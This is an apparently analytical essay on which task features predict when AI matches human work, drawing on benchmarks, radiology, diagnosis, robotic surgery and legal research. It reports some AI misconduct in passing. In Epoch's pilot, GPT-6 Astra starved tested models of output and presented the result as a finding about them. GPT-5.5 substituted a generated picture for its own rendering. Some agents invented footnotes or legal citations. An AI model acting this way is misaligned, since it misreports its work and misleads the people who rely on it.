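Deterministic tasks are usually the ones a computer can check, so the two datasets differ in who or what grades the work, as well as in the work itself. A test fails a program for one wrong line, but a manager may accept a plan with one weak point. The grader and the format may matter more than the subject, because computer and mathematical tasks in the MIT data have a slope of −0.29, hardly different from the rest. If so, long tasks look harder for AI when graded automatically than when graded by people, even though automatic checks make the same tasks easier to train on. Neither slope shows whether AI masters checkable tasks first.

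According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), METR's horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where the model has to look at a screen and click than for METR's headline tasks. A five-hour horizon could become three minutes. So even within computer work, tasks that need vision have come later, which fits the sensorimotor predictor better than any of METR's other results.

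### Tides, waves and the idea of an order

Mertens and colleagues use their slope to distinguish two patterns of progress. In a "crashing wave", AI quickly goes from nearly always failing at a group of tasks to nearly always succeeding, then moves on to the next group. In a "rising tide", it improves at everything together. Their data looks like a rising tide, since newer models beat older ones by about the same amount at every task length, and gains were similar across most job families. On tasks of an hour and a half, the best models went from 60% usable answers in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If that continued, they would reach 88% to 97% on most of these tasks by 2030.

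Each year of progress multiplied the odds of a usable answer by about 1.5. The odds range from about 1 to 1 in legal work to 2.2 to 1 in repair work, so if all job families keep improving at that rate, legal work will reach repair work's current level in about two years. An economist who ranked the written tasks in exactly the reverse order would therefore be wrong by only about two years on when AI reaches a given level on any of them. The gap between written tasks and the tasks GPT-4 excluded at the start is larger, but this study can't measure it.

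An average success rate of 60% could mean that AI succeeds on every task 60% of the time, or that it always succeeds on 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest. In the second case, an employer could immediately hand over the tasks AI always completes, but in the first case it couldn't hand over any. The shallow slope shows that task length doesn't separate certain successes from certain failures, but some other feature of a task might.

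### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that OpenAI built from the real work of professionals with 14 years' experience on average. It covers the nine largest sectors of the US economy and, in each, the occupations that earn the most in total and do at least 60% of their work digitally. That gave 44 occupations and 1,320 tasks. Each task has a request, often some reference files, and the document, spreadsheet or design that an expert produced in response. For the 220 published tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabeled human and AI versions side by side and said which was better. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

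Claude Opus 4.1, the best model of the time, won or tied 47.6% of these comparisons. In some occupations several models came near parity with the experts, while in others every model scored low. The strongest models came closest to the experts in government, retail and wholesale work. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* lists grants management specialists, software developers and editors among the professions where AI matched or beat the human on much of the work. It describes AI as succeeding on well-defined projects whose whole context fits into a prompt. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, which left it to work out where to find data and what format to use.

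Results also varied by output format. *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (The Decoder, 2025) reports figures from the paper in which Claude won 45% to 48% of the time on spreadsheets, PDFs and slides but only 14% on plain text, where GPT-5 won 22%. This seems to conflict with the data availability predictor, because language models are trained on more plain text than any other format. However, the occupations that submit plain text differ from those that submit slides, so the gap may partly reflect the work rather than the format.

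GDPval also lets us put a number on the cost of checking. The average task took an expert 404 minutes, and reviewing an AI version took 109. Suppose the expert tries the model once and redoes the task if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

$$E = M + R + (1-w)H$$

where *M* is the model's time, *R* the review time, *H* the time to do the task by hand and *w* the model's win rate. GPT-5 took between four and five minutes and had a win rate of 39.0%, so the expected time is about 360 minutes, a saving of roughly 11%. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of the time and would have made the expert slower. The break-even win rate is about 28%. If review took ten minutes instead of 109, the break-even would be about 4%, so people can profitably hand over easily checked work long before AI is good at it.

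The scores have since risen quickly. GPT-5.2 had reached parity with the experts by February 2026, according to Epoch AI, and LLM Reference's *GDPval* lists 84.9% as OpenAI's official score in April. Companies then seem to have lost interest in the benchmark. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, as EconoTimes (2026) noted in October. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) offers a harder test limited to eleven high-value fields, including law, finance and chip design. The best model scored 12% on it in November.

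By GDPval's measure, AI has reached level 1 for a large share of digital professional tasks, but the standard rises as experts start using AI. In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) reran the 220 public tasks with an open model, GLM 5.2, and an AI judge, and compared the model's work with that of experts who had used AI. GLM 5.2 matched those experts only about half as often as it matched experts working alone. Its success rate was highest in personal service work, such as a concierge's travel itineraries, though engineering work produced the most dollar value per task.

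The test cannot settle which predictor is better. Patwardhan and colleagues left out manual labor and tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication with other people. They found that more digital occupations involve more non-routine thinking and less routine or manual work. Choosing digital occupations therefore removed much of the routine work that the 2003 model would predict AI masters first. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, add that the tasks are so self-contained that high scores would not imply AI can automate an entire digital profession.

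### The Remote Labor Index

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought 240 finished projects, most of them from freelancers on Upwork, along with each client's brief and the files the freelancer worked from. The projects cover 23 kinds of work, including 3D design, architecture, video, audio and data analysis. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the mean was 28.9 hours and $633. Human evaluators compare the AI's version with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. They agree with one another more than 94% of the time.

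In October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5% of projects. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8, and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

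The odds of passing rose about 27-fold in 13 months, much faster than the 1.5-fold a year for written tasks in the MIT data. Some of the rise came from a better setup. By July each model had a full desktop with over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticized the first one's work until it accepted the result. But the models in the MIT study all date from August 2025 or earlier, and its 2030 forecast, which Mertens and colleagues call an upper bound, may be too slow.

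In July, pass rates here stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer, whereas GDPval's win rates fell steadily with length. The Center for AI Safety suggests that length measures difficulty within a field such as coding but not across very different kinds of work. Models finished some coding and digital art projects in minutes that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly. A transcription is easy to check by playing it back, so verifiability would not have predicted that AI would master it late. Sensorimotor demand better predicts the difficulty of both tasks because they depend on following sound or moving images over time, although neither involves physical work.

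The three projects that the Center for AI Safety describes in detail show how AI work failed in July:

- For an engagement ring with a new center stone, Fable 5's 3D model looked far better than earlier ones, but the prongs were crude.
- For a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company, the newer models kept the pictures in time with the voiceover more smoothly.
- For a bathroom redesign, Fable 5 drew the most accurate floor plan, and GPT-5.5 handed in a handsome picture from an image generator in place of a rendering of its own crude 3D model.

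A client would have rejected all three of Fable 5's attempts. The bathroom project also shows why this kind of work is hard to check by machine, since someone has to open the 3D file to see that the picture wasn't made from it. The Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge tuned to agree with human evaluators on older models. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%.

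This evidence partly supports verifier's law and partly counts against it. Freelance design has no easy automatic check, and as the law predicts, AI was very bad at it in 2025 while already strong at programming. But the pass rate then rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in little over a year, though no one had shown a reliable check. Skills learned on checkable tasks, such as writing code and operating software, may have carried over, or developers may have found better graders. Either way, low verifiability seems to have protected these freelancers for a year or two at most.

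### Tasks from one workplace

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the leading models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. Hong and colleagues count this as failure because someone would have had to reject or revise every piece of work. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that calls for judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing so little output that 22% of runs returned no answer, and then presented this as a finding about the models. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that the newest models still fell short of the employee standard.

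Those results exclude one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch AI removed the task from the test and now partly automates it, which puts basic charts near level 2. If a test drops tasks once AI has mastered them, its results will keep showing failure however fast AI improves.

### Clerical work and payroll

Clerical work should be easy for AI because it is routine and its results are easy to check, but the measured results are only slightly better than average. In the MIT study, 63.9% of answers were usable for office and administrative support, against 60.0% overall. *JobBench*, a test of AI agents on professional tasks, covers bookkeeping and accounting clerks, the nearest occupation to payroll. GPT-5.4 scored 19 for that occupation, against 38.9 across all occupations, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 51, against 36.7. The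 wide spread probably reflects a small number of tasks per occupation, but the scores don't suggest that bookkeeping was especially easy for the models of early 2026.

One reason may be that clerks work through other people's software. In the February trial described by Epoch AI, agents had to move a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter site Substack and to Epoch AI's own website, which takes a person about two hours. Claude struggled to copy and paste the text, and ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text but made up the footnotes. The agents did worse on this job than on writing the article, even though a person could write down its steps. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* described a model that fills in online forms and updates customer records. It reported a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, the set of long office tasks, at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol had scored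 65.7% and needed about 75 minutes.

None of this evidence measures how well a language model runs a payroll from start to finish. A payroll run needs personal data and usually proprietary software, and GDPval excludes both. The MIT study reports results only for whole job families, and its self-contained examples could not include a firm's real time sheets.

Machines mastered payroll calculation long before language models existed. Payroll programs work out each employee's pay and deductions, and nobody recalculates every payslip by hand. The list of test tasks defines the output as correct pay and deductions, and by that standard payroll reached level 3 decades before the other nine tasks. For the queries and corrections that clerks still handle, the best available evidence is the middling bookkeeping scores. If only trained models count as AI, payroll should be left unrated, which would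 also remove the clearest case among the ten tasks of routineness predicting mastery.

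## Medicine

Medicine depends on physical work and confidential records, which the tests in the last section left out. Doctors also do three of the ten test tasks. There are plenty of recorded examples of chest X-ray readings, diagnosing from a case takes no physical skill, and removing a gallbladder is physical, poorly recorded and hard to judge.

### Reading a chest X-ray

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who co-developed the 2012 ImageNet network, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

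He had good reason to expect an early start, given the hospitals' archives of films and reports. In 2017 the US National Institutes of Health released 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. Nobody had to mark the films by hand, since software had searched the radiologists' reports for 14 findings and turned them into labels. Within months a Stanford team had trained a network called CheXNet on the collection and compared it with four radiologists on 420 films. The team scored them all on pneumonia with a measure called F1:

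$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here *R* is the share of real cases the reader caught, and *P* is the share of the reader's positive calls that were correct. CheXNet scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387, so AI had reached level 1 on one finding about a year after Hinton spoke. Both scores are low, partly because radiologists often disagree about what counts as pneumonia on an X-ray.

A network trained on labels from old reports can also learn a shortcut of the kind described earlier. The Australian radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner and his colleagues examined a network for detecting collapsed lungs in the same collection. Most of the films labeled with a collapsed lung also showed a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat one, so doctors had already diagnosed those patients. The network's AUC was 0.94 on films with a drain and 0.77 on films without.

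Hospitals still need radiologists. *The New York Times* reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic had about 400 of them, 55% more than in 2016, and that American training programs offered a record number of places that year. Hinton told the newspaper that he had been speaking only about image analysis and had been wrong about the timing. Most of the core tasks that O\*NET lists for radiologists involve other work, and cheaper image analysis may also lead doctors to order more scans.

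Still, some software reports films with no doctor involved. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit received a European certificate for ChestLink, which writes the report when it rates a chest X-ray as normal with high confidence and passes all others to a radiologist. A Danish study published in 2023 tested this approach with a commercial program on films from 1,529 patients. The program flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal films. At that level of caution, it cleared only 120 of the 429 normal ones, which would save radiologists from reading about 8% of all the films.

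More recent evidence mostly concerns radiologists and software working together. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, published in 2025, radiologists who used AI in breast screening found 29% more cancers and did 44% fewer readings. Northwestern Medicine, a hospital network in Illinois, gave its radiologists AI-written drafts for almost 12,000 X-rays, and the average time to write a report fell from 189 seconds to 160. A saving of about 15% suggests that radiologists still check most of what the software writes. General-purpose models were much weaker at the time. On a 2025 set of 50 difficult scans of several kinds, specialists got 83% right, trainees 45% and GPT-5 30%, although developers have released several generations of models since.

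On chest X-rays, AI reached level 1 for single findings in 2017 and level 3 for a small group of clearly normal films in 2022. Nobody has shown that it has reached level 2. The FDA-cleared software and Aidoc's drafts described earlier are still designed for a radiologist who reads every film.

AI started early in radiology because large collections of scans and reports were available. Those collections also explain some of its gaps, since they usually don't include the conversation with the surgeon who ordered the scan or what later happened to the patient.

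### Diagnosing from a case

The strongest test of AI diagnosis appeared in *Science* on October 22, 2026. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents MAI-DxO, software that has a language model act as a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, debate them and choose the next test.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* turned 304 teaching cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which tend to be ones that puzzled hospital doctors, into interactive exercises. The doctor or the AI starts with a short summary, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to a diagnosis. A separate language model, called the gatekeeper, holds the full case and reveals a finding only when asked for it. Each visit and test adds to a bill. This is harder and more realistic than choosing from a list of answers, because the doctor or the AI has to decide what to find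 out.

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians with reference materials | Physicians without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard journal cases | 83% | 36% | 22% |
| Typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% | not reported |

The right-hand column comes from Park (2026), a Korean news report titled *의사보다 낫네* ("Better than a doctor"). Park also gives Microsoft's estimate that the system cut testing costs to between a third and a half of those of existing systems. MAI-DxO did about equally well on both sets, while the physicians did 11 points better on the ordinary cases, so MAI-DxO's lead shrank from 47 points to 33. Having read widely helps with unusual diseases, which a generalist may never have seen. Park also reports an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that the physicians were internists and general practitioners, whereas a hospital would send such cases to specialists or a team.

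Simulated cases leave out much of a doctor's work. Somebody has already examined the patient, decided which details matter and written them down in medical language. The gatekeeper answers every question clearly, but a real patient may forget when the pain started or not mention heavy drinking. Every journal case also has a definite diagnosis, usually an unusual one, so the test can't show whether the system would worry healthy people with unnecessary scans. Diagnosis is also only one step towards a cure, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes.

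Another *Science* study got closer to real work by using hospital records. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that researchers gave an AI model the electronic records of emergency patients at Beth Israel in Boston and graded its diagnoses at three moments, from triage to admission. The model did better overall than two experienced physicians who had the same limited information. *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (epocrates, 2026) identifies the model as OpenAI's o1 and advises doctors to treat such models as a second opinion until they are tested on patients as they arrive. OpenAI released o1 in 2024, so AI probably reached level 1 on written cases more than a year before *Science* published the study.

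These records were messy, but nurses and doctors had still written them after seeing the patient. The largest study with patients in the room comes from OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi. In 2025 they followed 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Some clinicians had a tool that read their notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the visits found that these clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. There was no significant difference between the two groups' patients in how many said they felt better afterwards. Like the Swedish screening trial, this study tested people working with software, so it doesn't show how the software would do alone.

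Microsoft has arranged its own study with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Park describes it as under way and EconoTimes as planned.

### Prescribing without a doctor in Utah

The nearest thing to level 3 in medicine is a set of pilot programs in Utah, where the state can relax its rules for companies that agree to test AI services under supervision. In January 2026, the company Doctronic began using AI to renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions, covering nearly 200 common medications. The AI asks the patient the usual questions, then either renews the prescription or refers the patient to a doctor.

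In October Utah added three pilots, covering acne treatment, refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). The acne pilot goes further than renewal because the AI issues the first prescription. It runs for one year and covers only topical treatments (Sunil, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, 2026). The company behind it, Nolla Health, charges from $4.99 a month.

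*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews each decision after the AI makes it. After that, physicians check only a weekly sample. By the definition used here, the pilot reaches level 3 with its 501st patient.

We can work out how much the early stages could prove. If the AI makes a serious mistake with probability *p* and nobody sees one in *n* patients, then with 95% confidence

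$$p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an AI treats 100 patients without a serious mistake, we can rule out a serious-mistake rate above about 3%. With 500 patients, we can rule out a rate above 0.6%. Those limits are reassuring for a skin cream but far too high for a blood thinner. Acne is therefore a sensible choice, since it is visible in a photograph, the AI can choose from only a short list of treatments, and a mistake seldom does lasting harm.

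Renewing a prescription requires even less of the AI, since a doctor has already made the diagnosis and picked the drug. Massenkoff and McCrory had found this kind of task to be fully exposed in theory but absent from the records of Claude use. Utah gave legal permission for it. Both pilots start with a condition that somebody has already named or that the patient can see, so neither tests whether AI can diagnose from a case at level 3.

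### Removing a gallbladder

Surgeons have long operated through robots that only copy their hand movements. The maker of the da Vinci, the best-known of these machines, counted about 3.15 million procedures in 2025. In July 2026 surgeons at the University of California San Diego removed the gallbladders of two live pigs with a humanoid robot in the lead surgeon's place. Two surgeons controlled the robot remotely, according to Shi (2026) in *US scientists use Chinese humanoid robot to carry out keyhole surgery*. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) reports that surgeons made the openings in the abdomen and that a human assistant did most of the bedside work. The team had to recalibrate the robots several times, which slowed the operations, according to UC San Diego's *Surgeons use teleoperated humanoid robots to perform live surgery*.

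A surgeon does the seeing and deciding in these operations, so they are not evidence of AI skill. They do show that a general-purpose machine has hands good enough to remove a gallbladder, and that the sensorimotor skill AI lacks is control of those hands.

In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Johns Hopkins and Stanford trained a da Vinci robot to clip and cut the duct and artery that attach the gallbladder to the body. The robot succeeded on all eight pig gallbladders in the test, none of which were in its training data.

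*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* explains how the robot works. People first operated it by hand on 34 samples of pig tissue, producing about 17 hours of recordings, and annotators described each step in words. Every three seconds, one of the robot's two models uses the latest camera frames to pick the next instruction, such as placing the second clip on the left tube. The other model turns the instruction into about two seconds of movement. If a clip misses, the first model issues a correction instead. The robot corrected itself about six times per operation, according to ZME Science's *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans*.

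The headline of Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) goes too far. In it, Axel Krieger, who led the work, divides a gallbladder removal into three large parts, and the robot did only the second. The tissue came from butchers, so it did not bleed or move with breathing. People loaded the clips and changed the tools, which a nurse normally does, and the robot was about 41% slower than the one surgeon the team compared it with.

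*Autonomous Dissection in Robotic Cholecystectomy* (Oh, Borgioli and colleagues, 2025) covers the part of the operation that Kim and colleagues left out. One robot arm gripped and stretched the gallbladder while the other cut it away from a pig's liver, again outside the body. The team chose this operation because its steps are standardized and the organ has clear edges. Both groups have automated parts of the operation on dead tissue, but nobody has combined the parts into a complete operation that other researchers have been able to examine.

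A company reports a complete operation by AI. According to *No Hands on Deck*, an article from the patent law firm Mewburn Ellis, the Chinese surgical robot Toumai removed a live pig's gallbladder and finished 88% of the steps at the first attempt. The AI had trained on 23,000 recorded operations. This result deserves less weight than the published experiments because it comes from one animal and is the company's own account.

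The best-documented work on live animals involves the appendix. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) clipped small sensors to a surgeon's ordinary instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations, totaling 135 minutes, on four live rabbits. A model trained on these recordings then controlled two robot arms in four other rabbits. In three, it went from gripping the appendix to cutting it with an electric current without the surgeon touching the instruments. In the fourth, a safety limit stopped the robot before the model could act, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits were alive a week later.

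The model controlled the arms for 15 to 34 seconds per animal. The surgeon placed the instruments and specified the phase of the operation for the model, because the model identified the same phase as the surgeon only 24.6% of the time.

| Experiment | Tissue | Result | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, clipping and cutting | Pig gallbladders outside the body | 8 of 8 | Loaded clips, changed tools |
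| Toumai, whole gallbladder removal | One live pig | Finished; 88% of steps at the first attempt | None, by the company's account |
| Yee and colleagues, gripping and cutting the appendix | Live rabbits | 3 of 4 | Placed instruments, chose the phase, finished one by hand |
| *ProCut*, cutting along a line | Chicken skin | Half of attempts | Marked the line, stretched the skin |

The last row comes from *ProCut* (2026), published in October. Cutting soft tissue along a planned line still fails half the time in a laboratory, even when a person holds the skin tight.

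Eight successes out of eight are compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%, by the formula above. Surgeons injure the bile duct in roughly three to five of every thousand keyhole gallbladder removals. To show that a robot does no worse than three in a thousand, a team would need about a thousand operations in a row without such an injury. Gallbladder surgery has therefore not reached level 1. Erdil put surgeons on his late list in 2024, and nothing since then contradicts him.

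### Why surgery lags

The surgical robotics papers mostly attribute the difficulty to a lack of data. *SurgVIL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that regulators and robot makers often restrict access to the movement records of hospital robots, so researchers train on rubber models. One policy picked up a needle 85% of the time on such a model but only 5% of the time on pig tissue. Adding videos of real operations, with the instrument's movements estimated from the images, helped a good deal, although the estimates were off by 6 to 10 millimeters. Ordinary keyhole surgery records only video, which is why Yee and colleagues built their sensors.

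This result supports the view that developers can produce the missing data. About two and a quarter hours of the right recordings were enough to train a usable policy for a short part of an operation. Practice on dead rabbits added almost nothing once the team had enough recordings from live ones, so the data has to come from live animals, which is expensive.

Surgical models are also hard to check. The easy way to judge one is to measure how closely its predicted movements match a surgeon's recorded ones. When Yee and colleagues tried a series of designs, they found only by running the models that the ones that matched better were less safe. As the prediction error fell from 0.152 to 0.142, the share of simulated runs in which the instrument moved too far from its entry point rose from 6% to 69%.

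Simulators might eventually let surgical models practice. Health Data Management's *Johns Hopkins tests surgical robots in simulated operating rooms* (2026) describes digital replicas that show how a robot copes with unfamiliar situations. Yee and colleagues cite an experiment in which models trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator did three assistant's tasks in a live animal, including picking up gauze. But they consider simulated soft tissue too unreliable for training models to cut.

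### Which predictor got the order right

| Task | What AI has reached | Routineness | Data | Verifiability | Sensorimotor demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a chest X-ray | Level 1 on single findings in 2017; level 3 on some normal films in 2022 | Low | High | Medium | Medium |
| Diagnosing from a case | Level 1 on written cases by 2025 or 2026 | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Removing a gallbladder | No level | Low | Low | Low | High |

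Data availability is the only predictor that gives this order. Verifiability ties X-rays and diagnosis and puts surgery last, for a rank correlation of 0.87. Sensorimotor demand puts diagnosis ahead of X-rays, for a correlation of 0.5. Erdil's variance rule also puts diagnosis first but ties the other two tasks, for a correlation of 0. Routineness rates all three tasks the same, so it doesn't predict an order.

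A perfect score is weak evidence here, because three tasks have only six possible orders. The score also depends on what counts as reading an X-ray. The list of test tasks defines the output as a complete report, and by that standard AI matched doctors on written cases first. Sensorimotor demand then gets the order exactly right, and data availability drops to 0.5. I would give more weight to the earlier dates, because they come from published comparisons with radiologists, but requiring a complete report is also reasonable.

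The predictors all imply that AI will master surgery late, so its timing can't show which predictor is best. Experiments are more informative. A surgeon can operate through a humanoid robot, and a model can learn a short stretch of surgery from a couple of hours of good recordings, which suggests that a lack of data matters at least as much as the difficulty of the movements.

### How much law and liability matter

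The law explains the dates better for some of the three tasks than for others. For X-rays, it explains part of the gap between countries. A European certificate has let software report normal chest films on its own since 2022, while the FDA's latest clearance still requires a radiologist. But American law doesn't forbid AI from working alone. In 2018 the FDA allowed a program to look for diabetic eye disease in photographs without a specialist, and its maker accepted liability for the program's mistakes. Even where software may report chest films alone, it handles only the easiest ones, so its ability sets the limit there.

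Law matters most for diagnosis and prescribing. The models that write prescriptions in Utah would work just as well in Nevada, where they aren't allowed to prescribe, and Doctronic had to arrange malpractice insurance that covers its AI. A legislature could change the law in a year, but evidence on patient outcomes would be harder to speed up. Regulators are right to want that evidence, and nobody has yet produced it for an AI that diagnoses alone.

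The law has hardly affected the automation of surgery, because no team has shown a robot that can reliably remove a gallbladder by itself. Krieger wants a surgeon always to supervise. ESCRS's *A New Era in Cataract Surgery* describes ten robotic cataract cases from October 2025. The surgeon kept full control in five and split the other five between control and supervision.

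## Law

Lawyers spend most of their time reading and writing, and courts have published their decisions for centuries, so law should be one of the first professions AI masters if the order depends on how many recorded examples exist. But lawyers often disagree about whether a piece of legal writing is good, and a judge's ruling on it can take months. Law should therefore come late if the order depends on how easily work can be checked. We can compare these predictions with the results so far on the two legal test tasks, finding the authorities on a point and drafting a brief.

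### The bar examination

In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Examination, which most American states use to license lawyers. That was above the pass mark in all of those states, and OpenAI put it at around the top 10% of test takers.

In 2024, Eric Martínez, then at MIT, recalculated GPT-4's percentile on the bar exam. The claim that it scored in the top 10% seemed to rest on the February sitting, when many candidates are repeating an exam they failed in July. He put GPT-4 at about the 62nd percentile overall and the 42nd on the essays among first-time takers, and at about the 48th overall and the 15th on the essays among people who passed and so became lawyers. He could reproduce the multiple-choice score, but he doubted the essay scores because the graders had not followed the official guidelines.

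GPT-4 did much better on the half of the bar exam that has an answer key, even though both halves test the same law. The exam leaves out most of what makes legal work hard. It gives candidates all the facts in a few paragraphs, and they answer from memory. A practicing lawyer has to work out which state's law applies, whether a decision is still valid, and what the client forgot to mention.

### Finding the authorities

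In 2024 Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested AI research tools from the two main legal publishers, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, on about 200 questions. The tools gave false or wrongly sourced answers to between 17% and 33% of the questions. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still cites that range. General-purpose chatbots had done far worse in an earlier study by some of the same researchers.

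The Stanford team counted two kinds of error, stating the law wrongly and citing a real source that doesn't support the claim. The second is much harder for a machine to catch than an invented case. A sample question published by the testing company Vals AI shows why. A Virginia freight company leases two refrigerated trailers through a finance company, the trailers break down, and the manufacturer goes bankrupt. The freight company must keep paying, because section 8.2A-407 of the Virginia Code makes a business's payments under a "finance lease" irrevocable once it accepts the goods.

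A program can confirm in a second that this section exists. To confirm that it settles the question, someone has to check that the lease counts as a finance lease, which it does partly because the client received a copy of the purchase contract before signing. To confirm that the answer is complete, someone has to rule out exceptions in other statutes and later decisions, which could mean searching all of Virginia law.

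The first careful comparison with lawyers was Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025). Large law firms supplied 200 questions with reference answers. Four AI products answered them in July 2025, and so did lawyers from an American firm, who had two weeks and could use any research tool except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had written them. Accuracy counted for half the score, the quality of the sources for 40%, and presentation for 10%. The AI products scored 74% to 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%.

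Lawyers still did better on four of the ten types of question, and most of the AI products did worse when a question involved the law of more than one state. The comparison probably favors AI slightly, because the questions specified which jurisdiction to search and vendors could withdraw a product before publication. The lawyers' shorter answers may also have lost marks for omitting points in the reference answers. Even so, these results are enough to date level 1 for finding authorities to July 2025, on self-contained questions.

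Newer tests set a higher standard. For *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 15 practicing attorneys wrote 413 questions, spending about four hours on each. Every question has a checklist, averaging nine items, of what a correct answer must contain, including the authorities it must cite. An answer passes only if it meets every item and all its links lead to the sources it names. AI agents had up to three hours per question and could search the web and a free database of court decisions.

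The best of the 13 models, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 42.9% of the questions, although it earned 85.4% of the available points. Only 4.3% of all runs met the whole checklist but failed on a bad link, so invented or broken citations alone caused few of the failures. More often, the answer left out something important. Every model did worse on questions that required reconciling conflicting authorities.

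Progress since then has been quick. On November 5, Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), a leaderboard that covers 208 of the questions, listed Opus 4.8 at 43.75% and the new leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, at 55.77%. Three other models were one question behind the leader, though one of them cost $0.59 per question and another cost $23.06.

When Drozdov and colleagues took away the search tools, Opus 4.8's score fell from 42.9% to 8.7%, and every other model's score fell as well. Models do not remember enough law to answer questions like these, so published decisions help mainly as material to look up during the work. This is another reason the bar exam, which tests memory, was a poor guide to how well models do legal work.

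Finding legal authorities has not reached level 2, because a lawyer can't tell which 56% of the answers are complete and has to check them all. The 56% figure understates performance on the test task, however, because the checklist covers the whole legal answer and the task asks only for the statutes and decisions.

### Invented cases in court

Many people have skipped even the easy check of whether the decisions they cite exist. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca* for relying on decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The case is one of the early entries in *AI Hallucination Cases*, researcher Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions about filings that contain content invented by AI.

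The database held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, roughly 90% of them written that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By October 10, 2026, it held 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal software company.

The count can't give an error rate because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI. It has grown partly because more people use these tools and judges now look for fake citations. It also includes filings by people who represent themselves and may not know how to look up a case. It probably misses many errors that are harder to detect. A clerk notices when a cited case doesn't exist, but everyone may miss it when a real case doesn't quite support the point it is cited for.

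According to UNC Law Library, one state has changed its court rules to require filers to verify that their authorities exist and are "accurately cited". Software could now take over checking that an authority exists, but someone still has to read it to confirm that it is cited accurately.

### Drafting a brief

Two randomized trials have measured how AI affects legal writing. In one, from 2023, Jonathan Choi, Amy Monahan and Daniel Schwarcz gave 60 law students at the University of Minnesota four assignments, including a complaint and a client memo, and let them use GPT-4 on some. GPT-4 made them 12% to 32% faster, depending on the assignment, but improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently.

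In a 2025 study, Schwarcz and another team ran a similar experiment with newer tools and 127 students from Minnesota and Michigan. Students worked without AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or with a legal product that searches real sources before it answers. Both tools improved quality on four of six assignments. o1-preview raised productivity by 34% to 140% on the assignments where the gain was clear, with especially large gains for persuasive letters and for analyzing complaints. But it also led students to hand in more invented material, which the legal product did not.

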